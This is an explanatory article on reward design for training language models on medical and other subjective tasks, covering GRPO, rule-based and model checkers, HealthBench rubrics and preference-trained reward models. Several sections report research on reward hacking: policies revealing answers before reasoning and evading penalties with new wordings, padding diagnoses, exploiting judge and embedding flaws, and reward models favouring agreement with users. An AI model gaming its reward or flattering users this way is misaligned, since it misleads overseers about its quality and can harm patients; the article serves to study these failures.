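# Verifiable Rewards and Learned Reward Models for Tasks with Subjective Quality

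## How a language model is trained against a score

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Developers apply it to large language models that have already learned to predict text. The method needs a single number, the *reward*, for each answer the model writes. For a sum or a piece of code, a program can produce that number by checking the answer against a known result or a set of tests, which makes it a *verifiable reward*. A request to explain a treatment to a patient has no single correct answer, so for such tasks developers have usually relied on a *learned reward model*, a second model trained on people's or models' preferences to predict which answer a reader would prefer. A newer option is a *scoring program*, code that runs several checks on an answer, some by fixed rule and some by prompting another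 language model, and returns one number. Much of the testing of scoring programs has been in medicine, where mistakes do harm and expert time is expensive.

The training loop is much the same for any source of reward. The model being trained, called the *policy*, receives a prompt and generates several answers. The answers differ because the policy generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and draws each token from a probability distribution. The source of the reward, called the *grader*, assigns each answer a number. An update then adjusts the policy's parameters to make the tokens of high-scoring answers slightly more likely and those of low-scoring answers slightly less likely, and the loop moves on to other prompts. The loop never shows the policy a better answer than the ones it generated, so the policy can only move toward the best of its own answers.

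In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran this loop at a modest, fairly typical scale. Their policy, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers to each of about 20,000 medical prompts. They graded the answers with GPT-4o-mini as an *LLM judge*, which is a general-purpose model prompted to grade without further training for the job. One pass through the prompts therefore meant grading about 320,000 answers, all written during the run.

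### Group Relative Policy Optimization

A reward of 0.6 means little on its own. On an easy prompt it may be the worst of the batch and on a hard one the best, so the update needs a baseline to compare it with. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard method, gets the baseline from an extra network, the value function, which estimates the reward to expect from each point in the answer. That network is typically about as large as the policy. It is also hard to train, because the grader usually scores only the finished answer while the network has to be accurate at every token. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, dropped it. Their method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. Each answer then receives an *advantage*:

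advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose four answers to one prompt score 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. The mean is 0.6. The deviations from it are 0.2, 0, 0 and −0.2; their squares average 0.02, and the square root of that, the standard deviation, is about 0.14. The advantages come out at +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The update pushes the first answer up and the last one down by the same amount, and the two in the middle contribute nothing. (Some software divides by one less than the number of answers when it computes the standard deviation, which would give ±1.2 here and change nothing else.)

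| Rewards in the group | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.14 | +1.4, 0, 0, −1.4 |
| 0.62, 0.60, 0.60, 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.014 | +1.4, 0, 0, −1.4 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.7, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Only differences in reward within a group change the policy, so four equally good or equally bad answers produce no update. If the reward is a sum of points for separate requirements, any requirement that all the answers meet or all of them miss cancels out, because it adds the same amount to each answer's reward. Even a heavily weighted requirement, such as including a piece of safety advice, has no effect on a prompt where none of the sampled answers meets it.

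*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt than PPO, since the advantage depends entirely on how an answer compares with the others in its group. Shao and colleagues drew 64. Larger groups are more likely to include rare behaviour. If the policy mentions a certain warning in 2% of its answers, a group of 16 contains at least one mention about 28% of the time, and a group of 64 about 73% of the time. A rare success also receives a large advantage, about +3.9 for one correct answer scored 1 in a group of 16 where the rest score 0.

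Rewards in the second row of the table differ by hundredths, while those in the first row differ by tenths, yet the advantages are identical because dividing by the standard deviation scales any spread to the same size. This is useful if a gap of 0.02 reflects a real difference in quality, but if the gap is noise in the grader, training pushes the policy just as strongly in an arbitrary direction. Graders that return coarse or erratic scores for answers of similar quality therefore do more damage under GRPO than the size of their errors suggests.

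In the basic version of the method, every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training makes a false sentence in a winning answer more likely, along with the rest of the answer. Over many prompts these effects should average out, provided that false sentences do not tend to appear in winning answers.

GRPO limits the size of each update in two ways. It compares each token's probability under the updated policy with its probability under the policy that generated the answer, and once that ratio has moved a set distance from 1 in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further does not improve the training objective. GRPO also penalises the policy for drifting away from a reference copy of the model, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. PPO uses a similar penalty, which Shao and colleagues explain is meant to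 limit over-optimisation of the reward model, where the policy learns to exploit the reward model's errors.

DeepSeekMath tested GRPO on mathematics. After training on roughly 144,000 questions, its 7-billion-parameter model went from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder competition set MATH. The grader was a trained model, although code can check results in mathematics. GRPO's calculations are the same wherever the rewards come from, so researchers could apply it to medicine with little change, but they lacked a comparable supply of questions with known answers.

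### What a label is, and why explanations seldom have one

A *label* is a judgement attached to an example and taken as given during training. It may be a correct answer, such as option C on an exam question, or a rating, such as four out of five for a particular reply. It may also be a preference, which records that someone liked one reply better than another. A program can reuse a correct answer to grade everything the policy writes in response to that question, but a rating or preference applies only to the text that was judged, and the policy's next sample will be different text. A panel of doctors could not rate the 320,000 new answers in one pass of the run that Gunjal and colleagues describe, so developers who have ratings or preferences must first train a model to predict them for new answers.

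Medicine has plenty of exam questions with known correct answers. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), a suite of 30 medical benchmarks, includes MedMCQA, which has about 194,000 multiple-choice questions, many of them from Indian medical entrance exams. The suite also includes MedicationQA, which has only 674 questions. Members of the public asked them about their medicines on a US government health website, and experts wrote or checked each answer.

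Expert time explains much of the gap. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a Chinese benchmark of 2,500 open-ended cases, each with an expert-reviewed answer and a list of 30 requirements for grading. Writing a case took a physician from 8 hours for an easy one to 16 for a hard one, and an independent review took another 2 to 4. At those rates, the writing alone comes to nearly 30,000 physician-hours, and the resulting collection is about one-eightieth the size of MedMCQA.

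Two good explanations of the same treatment may share hardly a sentence, so an expert's answer cannot be used like an exam key. It can serve as a *reference answer*, one that people accept as good and compare others with, but somebody or something still has to judge the comparison. The reference may also be weak, and Warner and colleagues remark that some recent models know enough medicine to correct poor reference answers. The judge must also consider several qualities that can conflict. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) lists factual correctness, completeness, relevance, safety and quality of reasoning, which all matter in an open-ended answer.

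In an invented example of this difficulty, a patient who has just started warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks why regular blood tests are necessary. The tests measure how long the blood takes to clot. Too low a dose leaves a risk of clots, too high a dose causes bleeding, and the right dose varies from person to person and can change over time. The policy writes two answers.

Answer A is short: "The test shows whether your dose is right. If it is too low you could get a clot, and if it is too high you could bleed. Get urgent help for black or bloody stools, bleeding that won't stop, or a hard knock to the head."

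Answer B is several paragraphs long. It gives the same reason for the test, advises the patient to eat a steady amount of leafy greens, describes how often the clinic is likely to see them, and reassures them that most people get used to the routine. Everything in it is true, but it omits the signs of bleeding that need urgent care.

This question has no answer key. Many readers would prefer B, which is warmer and more thorough, but a clinician worried about safety would probably choose A. Zheng and colleagues gave their physicians 73 general criteria to draw on. One is whether an answer lists warning symptoms at the start when urgent care may be necessary. Another lists bleeding in a patient on anticoagulants, the class of drugs that includes warfarin, as an emergency worth covering. A grader has to reduce this disagreement to one score for each answer, and training then makes the policy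 write more answers like the one that scored higher.

### HealthBench

Many experiments in this field report their results on HealthBench, a test that OpenAI built with 262 physicians from 60 countries. It consists of 5,000 conversations about health, each ending at the point where the model must reply. According to Warner and colleagues, a language model generated most of the conversations from types of situation that physicians had listed, and others came from physicians' attempts to provoke bad answers and from a set of common health searches. Physicians then wrote a *rubric* for each conversation, a list of weighted criteria. Each *criterion* states one requirement that an answer either meets or fails. There are 48,562 criteria in all, with a median of 11 per conversation.

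Each criterion carries points, positive for something the answer ought to do and negative for something it ought to avoid. An LLM judge reads the conversation, the answer and one criterion at a time, and returns a verdict of met or not met. The score is the sum of the points for all the criteria met, divided by the total of the positive points available. A single answer can score below zero if it triggers enough penalties; the average over all conversations is clipped to lie between 0 and 1. An invented rubric for the warfarin question would work like this:

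| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why the test is necessary | +5 | met | met |
| Lists bleeding signs that need urgent care | +7 | met | not met |
| Gives advice on diet | +4 | not met | met |
| Says what follow-up to expect | +3 | not met | met |
| Reassures the patient | +2 | not met | met |
| States something false | −8 | not met | not met |
| Score | | 12/21 = 0.57 | 14/21 = 0.67 |

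B scores higher, so if these two answers formed a GRPO group, B would have an advantage of +1 and A would have −1, and training would make answers that omit the bleeding signs more common. If the urgent signs were worth 10 points instead of 7, A would lead 15 to 14, and the same two answers would move the policy in the opposite direction. Zheng and colleagues call this kind of scoring compensatory, meaning that strength on some criteria makes up for failure on others and no criterion has a required minimum.

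Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a version of the test in a UK government library of open-source evaluations, puts 39% of the criteria under completeness, 33% under accuracy, 16% under awareness of context, 8% under quality of communication and 4% under following instructions. These are shares of the number of criteria, not of the points, but they suggest that an answer can gain much more by covering another topic than by being easier to read.

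Doctors' scores fit this pattern. Physicians who wrote replies without AI help scored 0.13 on HealthBench, according to Inspect Evals, while those who could start from the answers of models available in April 2025 scored 0.48. On Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, hospital physicians' answers to 285 cases met only 34% of the criteria. The doctors probably scored low because they wrote briefly, as in Answer A, and a rubric gives points for what an answer includes, rather than because their advice was bad.

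A smaller version, HealthBench Consensus, keeps 3,671 of the conversations and replaces the individual rubrics with 34 criteria that several physicians validated. These criteria concern critical behaviours, such as sending someone to emergency care when needed. This subset is narrower, and a failure on it is easier to interpret. A hard version contains 1,000 conversations.

Published HealthBench scores are comparable only when the judge is the same. OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the judge. Warner and colleagues switched to GPT-5 mini because GPT-4.1 was slow and expensive, and Inspect Evals uses GPT-4o-mini by default. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.22, compared with 0.16 in OpenAI's paper, though GPT-4o scored 0.32 in both. On a sample of 250 consensus conversations, OpenAI's o1 had an error rate of 20%, compared with 8% in the paper. Sampling may explain part of that gap.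 A difference of a few hundredths between two papers is not evidence that one method is better than another.

HealthBench is useful for research on training mainly because its rubrics can be kept out of the reward and serve as *held-out criteria*, which are used only to evaluate a policy. Mahmoud and colleagues trained on other medical prompts with other rubrics and used HealthBench as an outside check. Such a check is only as reliable as the judge, however. When the benchmark appeared, Girish Nadkarni, who heads artificial intelligence at the Icahn School of Medicine in New York, warned that grading by AI "may hide errors shared by both model and grader", according to HealthDay's *OpenAI releases HealthBench dataset to test AI in health care*. A related risk arises when the same judge grades both training and test answers. In the main experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini graded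 answers during training and again on HealthBench, so a policy that had learned to exploit that judge's mistakes could have kept some of the benefit in the test.

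## Rewards that a program can verify

A verifiable reward comes from checking a policy's answer against a standard that existed before the policy answered, such as an answer key or a set of tests. Formally, it is a function V(x, y, y*) of the prompt x, the answer y and the standard y*. It usually returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

The word "verifiable" covers two separate properties. The first is that a fixed standard of truth exists, so whether an answer is right does not depend on who reads it. The second is that a deterministic program can apply that standard without a model interpreting the answer. An arithmetic problem has both properties, but many medical tasks have only one or neither.

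| | A deterministic program can apply the check | The check needs a reader, human or model |
|---|---|---|
| **A fixed standard of truth exists** | Option letter on an exam; result of a dose calculation | Diagnosis in free text, compared with the confirmed one |
| **No fixed standard of truth** | Word limit; required layout | Whether an explanation is clear and complete enough for a patient |

A program that compares strings will treat "heart attack" and "acute myocardial infarction" as different, even though they are the same diagnosis. A program can easily enforce a word limit, but an answer within the limit can still be false.

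*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces the term to Tülu 3, a 2024 training recipe that replaced the learned reward model with a program wherever a program could check the output. DeepSeek-R1 made the approach popular in 2025 by combining it with GRPO, and most open reasoning models now depend on it. By 2026 researchers had extended the method to medicine, science and open-ended writing, where the checker is often an LLM judge with a rubric. Some call this a generalised verifiable reward, although it may be neither general nor verifiable.

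### Exact match, tolerances, tests and formats

The simplest check is exact match. A program extracts the final answer, removes differences such as extra spaces, and compares the result with the answer key. A strict version rejects "0.5" when the key has "1/2", so most checkers add rules for equivalent forms. Checkers with these rules rarely accept a wrong answer, but they reject many correct ones. Gupta and Joshi collect results in which rule-based checkers rejected 7% to 14% of correct answers in mathematics and 42% to 65% in general science. An audit of four configurations of common mathematics checkers found that they accepted 54% to 95% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the key.

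A checker with a numerical tolerance accepts any number close enough to the answer key, and someone has to choose that tolerance. One audited checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct value was 10,000 or more. An error that small is harmless in a physical measurement, but it makes the answer to a counting problem incorrect.

Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. Their errors tend to be faulty programs that pass because no test triggers the fault. Measured pass rates on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, fell by up to 29% when researchers expanded its tests 80-fold.

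A format check looks only at layout, such as whether the reasoning and the final answer sit between the required markers. Even when the check is perfectly reliable, a response that passes it can be wrong. Developers use it alongside a correctness check, partly because the program has to find the final answer before it can check it.

The effect of a checker's mistakes on training depends on their pattern as well as their number. Let *a* be the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts and *b* the share of right answers that it rejects. If the mistakes are random, the gap in average reward between right and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to

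J = 1 − a − b

On MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of the MATH benchmark, one rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones, so J (the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted) was about 0.90. An LLM checker accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, for a J of about 0.50. While J stays above zero, random mistakes mostly just slow learning. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports similar tolerance. But Llama-3.1-8B, tested in the same series of experiments as Qwen2.5-7B, collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed.

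A checker's mistakes do much more harm when the policy can learn to trigger them. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled arithmetic experiment in which a checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python". The policy trained with that checker solved 0.6% of the problems, compared with 85.6% for one trained with a clean checker.

### Gains from random rewards

A policy's score can also rise for reasons unrelated to the check. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Random rewards often produced no gain in Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models.

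Their explanation is based on GRPO's limit on how far a token's probability can move in one update. The limit is a ratio, so it leaves more room for tokens that are already likely. With a limit of 20%, a token at 0.5 can rise to 0.6, while a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Random rewards could therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often writes its solutions as computer code without running it. This habit is associated with correct answers in these models, and its frequency rose from 65% to over 90% during training.

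Other researchers suspected that the model had memorized the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time. Llama3.1-8B did so 3.8% of the time. On a more recent set of problems, Qwen's figure dropped to zero. The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems and repeated the training. Correct rewards produced steady gains, random rewards produced no reliable improvement, and reversed rewards quickly damaged the model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also supports the memorization explanation, and identifies layers of the network that appear to switch the model from reasoning to recall.

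Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both explanations. They removed the limit on updates and still saw gains from random rewards, which counts against the first explanation. They also found gains in a version of Llama trained on a stronger model's outputs, and argue that random rewards help models that already answer most of the training problems correctly. The Llama result is weaker evidence against memorisation, because they report that the models behind that version also show signs of having seen MATH-500.

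Wrong answer keys differ from coin-flip rewards, but some early experiments suggested that they too did little harm. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) rechecked the supposedly wrong labels behind one such result and found that about 16% were right. After they removed these, training on the remaining wrong labels gave a MATH-500 score 9 points lower than training on clean labels, and no better than rewarding the policy only for putting its final answer in a box.

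The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including runs with meaningless rewards as controls. This advice matters for medicine, where many experiments use Qwen models and a gain over the untrained model could have several causes.

### Multiple-choice questions in medicine

Medical exam answers have a fixed standard and are easy to check. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MED-RLVR*, used PPO to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small model with no previous instruction training, on 10,178 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The model had to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and an option letter between another. It received a reward of −1 if the format was broken. If the format was right, it received 0 for a wrong letter and 1 for the correct one.

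They compared the result with *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, on the same questions. The two methods scored about the same on new questions from the same source. On 818 health questions from another benchmark, MMLU-Pro, the model trained by reinforcement learning was about 8 percentage points more accurate. However, the fine-tuned model had learned to give only the letter of the answer, with no reasoning. The 8-point difference may therefore come as much from reasoning before answering as from the reward. Training a comparison model on written reasoning would have separated the two effects, but it would have required someone to supply that reasoning.

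Midway through training, the policy began to state its answer in the first sentence of its reasoning and justify it afterwards. A language model writes from left to right, so reasoning that comes after the choice cannot improve it. Zhang and colleagues count this as *reward hacking*, which means raising the reward while moving away from the quality developers wanted to measure. When they penalised the behaviour, the policy switched to other wordings that revealed the answer early. Later it put its step-by-step reasoning before the marker that opens the reasoning section, leaving that section almost empty. By the end of training it mostly reasoned in the right place again, though some answers still showed the shortcuts. Penalising wrong letters made the results slightly worse, with lower accuracy and more early answers.

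*Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) analyses another weakness of multiple choice, which is that a policy can reach the right letter through wrong reasoning. With five options, a blind guess succeeds one time in five, and each success reinforces the reasoning that came before it. Adding options makes this less frequent. Removing the options nearly eliminates lucky guesses, but it also removes the plausible wrong answers that make a good exam question difficult.

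Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, tried to close the two shortcuts with explicit penalties:

reward = 1.0 × correctness − 0.5 × early answer − 0.3 × misplaced text

The last term simply counts the words before the opening marker. The early-answer term is less exact. A small model turns the reasoning into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the program measures how close this is to the embeddings of phrases such as "the correct answer is". The penalty applies above a set threshold and grows with the similarity. Even the full penalty leaves a correct, properly formatted answer with a reward of at least 0.5, while a wrong answer reached without answering early gets 0, so answering early is still rewarded whenever it leads to the right letter.

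The experiment was small, with 1,000 training questions and 200 test questions from each benchmark. In the table, violations are the share of answers that took either shortcut. Both versions of each model had fine-tuning and a correctness reward.

| Model and test | Violations without penalties | Violations with penalties | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, licensing exam | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
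| Qwen2.5-3B, MMLU-Pro health | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, licensing exam | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, MMLU-Pro health | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The penalties helped Qwen on both tests, but on the unfamiliar one Llama became less accurate and broke the rules more often. Untrained Llama's violation rate on the licensing exam was 0.03, lower than either trained version's. Tarek and Beheshti counted violations with the same kind of phrase matching and word count that supplied the penalties, so a policy that learned to reveal its answer in unfamiliar words, as the one in *MED-RLVR* did, would avoid the penalties and also be missed in the count.

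### Comparing free text with a reference answer

A multiple-choice exam question still has a known answer when its options are removed, but checking a response may then require a model that can recognise the same answer in other words. Su, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* with ExamQA, a collection of 638,000 Chinese college-level questions in 48 subjects, including law, economics, engineering and several branches of medicine. They deleted the options, translated the questions into English and kept the correct answers as references. The checking model receives the question, the reference and only the last line of the policy's response, where the final answer should be.

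When a model checks answers against a reference, the standard is fixed but the checker is not a deterministic program, so the check is useful only if the model's verdicts can be trusted. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On 500 test answers, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B each reached a kappa of about 0.83 with human graders, which Su and colleagues describe as almost perfect. Agreement was lowest in applied sciences, which include medicine, at 0.77 for GPT-4o and 0.73 for Qwen. There, the models disagreed with the human graders on roughly one answer in ten. The references were also very short, averaging about four words, so these results are weak evidence of how well models and humans would agree on a page of advice.

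For use in training, the researchers made a smaller checker, RM-7B, by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 160,000 verdicts from Qwen2.5-72B. They call it a reward model, but they trained it to match answers to references, without preference data. It can give either a *binary* reward of 0 or 1 or a *soft* reward, which is the probability it assigns to "correct" divided by the combined probability of "correct" and "incorrect". The table gives the accuracy of the resulting Qwen2.5-7B policies on ExamQA, in per cent, under GRPO and under REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm.

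| Source of the reward | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Exact match | 24.2 | 22.6 |
| RM-7B, binary | 27.3 | 25.0 |
| RM-7B, soft | 31.2 | 30.3 |

Soft rewards may help because they distinguish between answers that a binary reward would score the same. A policy that is right 15% of the time will produce no correct answer in at least a quarter of its groups of eight, and under GRPO it learns nothing from those groups if the reward is binary. A soft reward nearly always differs slightly between answers, and GRPO magnifies the difference, whether or not it is meaningful. On school mathematics, where the policy starts with much higher accuracy, soft rewards were no better than binary ones (64.0% against 64.8% with GRPO and RM-7B).

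As the training set grew from 20,000 to 100,000 questions, accuracy fell from 26.2% to 16.9% with exact-match rewards but rose from 30.8% to 35.0% with rewards from RM-7B. The quality of the checker also mattered a great deal. When an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model gave soft rewards under REINFORCE, the policy's accuracy ended at 10.9%, lower than before training.

Several results in the same paper make the advantage look less general. Qwen2.5-72B appears to have been used both to train RM-7B and to grade the test, so the two models may share errors. In runs with a third algorithm, RM-7B's soft rewards beat exact match by 3.7 points on ExamQA, but only by 1.0 point on outside mathematics benchmarks and 2.3 on general ones. When the policy was DeepSeek-Math-7B instead of a Qwen model, the lead on ExamQA was 0.8 points, and exact match scored higher on school mathematics, 49.3% to 40.6%.

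In *MediX-R1*, Mullappilly, Kurpath and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to open-ended questions about medical images. They trained on about 51,000 examples with a reward made of four checks. A small LLM judge decides whether the final answer matches the reference, yes or no, and an embedding model checks whether the two are close in meaning. The other two checks are for the format and for whether the policy named the right type of image, such as an X-ray or a CT scan. Format always has 10% of the weight, and most of the rest goes to the two comparisons with the reference.

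Averaged over a set of medical benchmarks, the model scored 0.570 before training. It scored 0.562 after training with string matching, 0.572 with the judge alone, 0.589 with the judge and the embeddings together, and 0.597 with all four checks. On questions without images, training with the judge alone lowered the score slightly, from 0.675 to 0.666. Most of the gain from using all four checks came on image questions, where the score rose from 0.376 to 0.431. A larger judge graded the benchmarks, and replacing it with GPT-5.1 or GPT-5 mini changed the scores by only about 0.005.

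Both comparisons with the reference could give credit to text that contained no answer. The embedding model gave full marks to a single dash when the reference was "renal artery". When the reference was "lung", the judge accepted a sentence with a placeholder where the answer should be. Mullappilly and colleagues responded by denying embedding credit to very short answers and those made up largely of punctuation, and by using several signals at once.

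Some exploits are harder to detect because they resemble medical reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) describes policies that added rare diseases to every case, or gave diagnoses so broad that they matched almost any reference. To counter this, the checker also compares the policy's diagnosis with those the original doctors considered and rejected, and penalizes it as too vague if it matches most of them. This works only for cases whose records include the rejected diagnoses.

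### What a correct final answer leaves out

All these systems check content only in the final answer. The checker in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* reads one line, and *MediX-R1* rewards a response for including reasoning, whatever that reasoning says. Gupta and Joshi point out that whether it is an error to reward a right answer reached through faulty steps depends on what the designer wants. If the designer wants valid reasoning, the reward is a false positive that even a perfect answer key will not detect.

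*Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026) goes further and scores each sentence of a model's reasoning about medical images by comparing it with reference reasoning for the same question. Most medical questions lack such reference reasoning. The paper also rewards an acceptable number of steps, which keeps the reasoning from becoming too short or too long but does not measure whether a patient would understand it.

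In the warfarin question, checking against a reference answer misses important differences in quality. Suppose the reference answer is "to check that the dose is right". Answer A, which lists the signs of dangerous bleeding, and answer B, which omits them, both pass. Under GRPO each gets an advantage of 0, so training does nothing to correct the omission. The same would happen if one answer used language the patient could not understand. A program could check each claim in an explanation and catch false ones, but B contains none. It would detect the missing bleeding signs only if someone had already decided that the answer should include them.

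## Reward models learned from preferences

People can often say which of two answers is better without being able to state the rule they used. A learned reward model is a scoring function trained on many such choices. Raters, either people or language models, compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers take a pretrained language model, replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number, and train the model to score the preferred answers higher. The reward model can then score any answer the policy produces.

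### From choices to scores

Most of these models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The sigmoid function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), converts any number z into a probability. The training loss for a pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice:

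loss = −ln sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0. The difference of 1.0 gives a predicted probability of 0.73 that a rater prefers A. If the rater chose A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the rater chose B, the loss is about 1.31, and the correction to the scores is nearly three times as strong.

| Chosen score minus rejected score | Probability given to the choice | Loss |
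|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| −1.0 | 0.27 | 1.31 |

Scores of 102.0 and 101.0 would give the same probability and loss as 2.0 and 1.0, because the formula uses only the difference. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that a reward model can add a different constant to the scores for each prompt and fit the preferences equally well. A score of 2.0 therefore does not mean that an answer is good, or that it is better than an answer to another prompt that scored 1.0.

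GRPO can work with such scores, since subtracting the group's average removes any constant added to them all. But it also rescales the scores in each group to the same spread. In a group of two answers, a gap of 0.1 therefore moves the policy as much as a gap of 3, even though a gap of 0.1 means that raters would split about 52 to 48.

### What raters would have to notice

Suppose 100 raters compare the two warfarin answers and 60 choose B because it is warmer and more thorough. The loss is lowest when r(B) exceeds r(A) by ln(60 ÷ 40), or about 0.41, so training on this reward would favour answers like B. The other 40 raters, who noticed that B leaves out the signs of bleeding, narrow the gap but do not reverse it. For the model to score A higher, most raters would have to notice the omission, know that it matters for a patient on warfarin, and give it more weight than B's extra advice and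 reassurance.

Even if every rater chose A, their votes would not record why. A is also shorter and plainer than B, so a model could fit this pair by rewarding brevity. To distinguish a preference for brevity from a preference for the warning, the training data must include other pairs, such as two long answers of which only one lists the bleeding signs. Without similar pairs about other drugs, the model may learn something specific to warfarin rather than the value of warnings in general.

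Raters can reward qualities nobody has written down, such as tone, the order of ideas or how well an explanation suits the person who asked, but the method needs many comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data helped, but going over the same data four times did not. At five minutes a pair, 2,000 comparisons would take a clinician about 170 hours. That threshold comes from GPT-3-generation models and may be lower now.

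Another drawback is that the standard ends up in the model's weights, where nobody can read or edit it. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model as compressing many kinds of preference into one opaque score. A hospital that wanted bleeding signs to count for more would have to collect new comparisons and train the model again instead of editing a line of text.

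Reward models also make more mistakes on answers unlike those they learned from. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on GPT-4.1's preferences between pairs of answers to health prompts, then used each one to train the same policy with GRPO. The trained policy scored 0.304 on HealthBench when the pairs came from the policy itself and 0.280 when they came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model. Combining the two sets doubled the data and left the HealthBench score at 0.303, but raised the policy's win rate against a fixed opponent from 26.8% to 30.7%. GPT-4.1 also judged those comparisons, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the extra pairs taught surface features that GPT-4.1 favors.

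### Length, style and other shortcuts

Length is the best-known shortcut. Longer answers often contain more, so raters choose them more often, and a model that learns to reward length will be right on many training pairs. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also studies paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text as features that reward models exploit. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds a test from pairs in which a person chose the shorter answer, even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting.

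Developers have tried to remove the length bias and have sometimes overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on a standard benchmark, RewardBench 2. For each of a set of school mathematics problems, they prepared a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a correct answer padded to more than twice that length. An unbiased model should score the padded correct answer above the wrong one as often as it does the unpadded correct answer. The oldest model picked the unpadded correct answer over the wrong one at about chance level, but did better when the correct answer was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and were more likely to prefer the wrong answer when the correct one was padded. A model with that bias might score the short warfarin answer higher, but it would also give a lower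 score to a long answer that included the bleeding signs.

Other biases matter at least as much for medical advice. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure" in front of correct answers, the five reward models' accuracy at picking them fell by an average of 22.6%. All five also scored an uncertain wrong answer below the same wrong answer stated flatly. In another test, the user's message suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise get right. The five models scored agreeing with the user higher between 24% and 63% of the time. Training a policy on such scores rewards it for sounding certain and for confirming what patients already believe.

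Some of these biases are easier to remove than others. Fein and colleagues found the direction in the model's internal activations that separates long answers from short ones and subtracted it. This cut the average correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt from 0.10 to 0.04, and lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 by less than one point. The same technique failed for the bias toward agreeing with the user, because subtracting the agreement direction also reduced agreement with users who were right.

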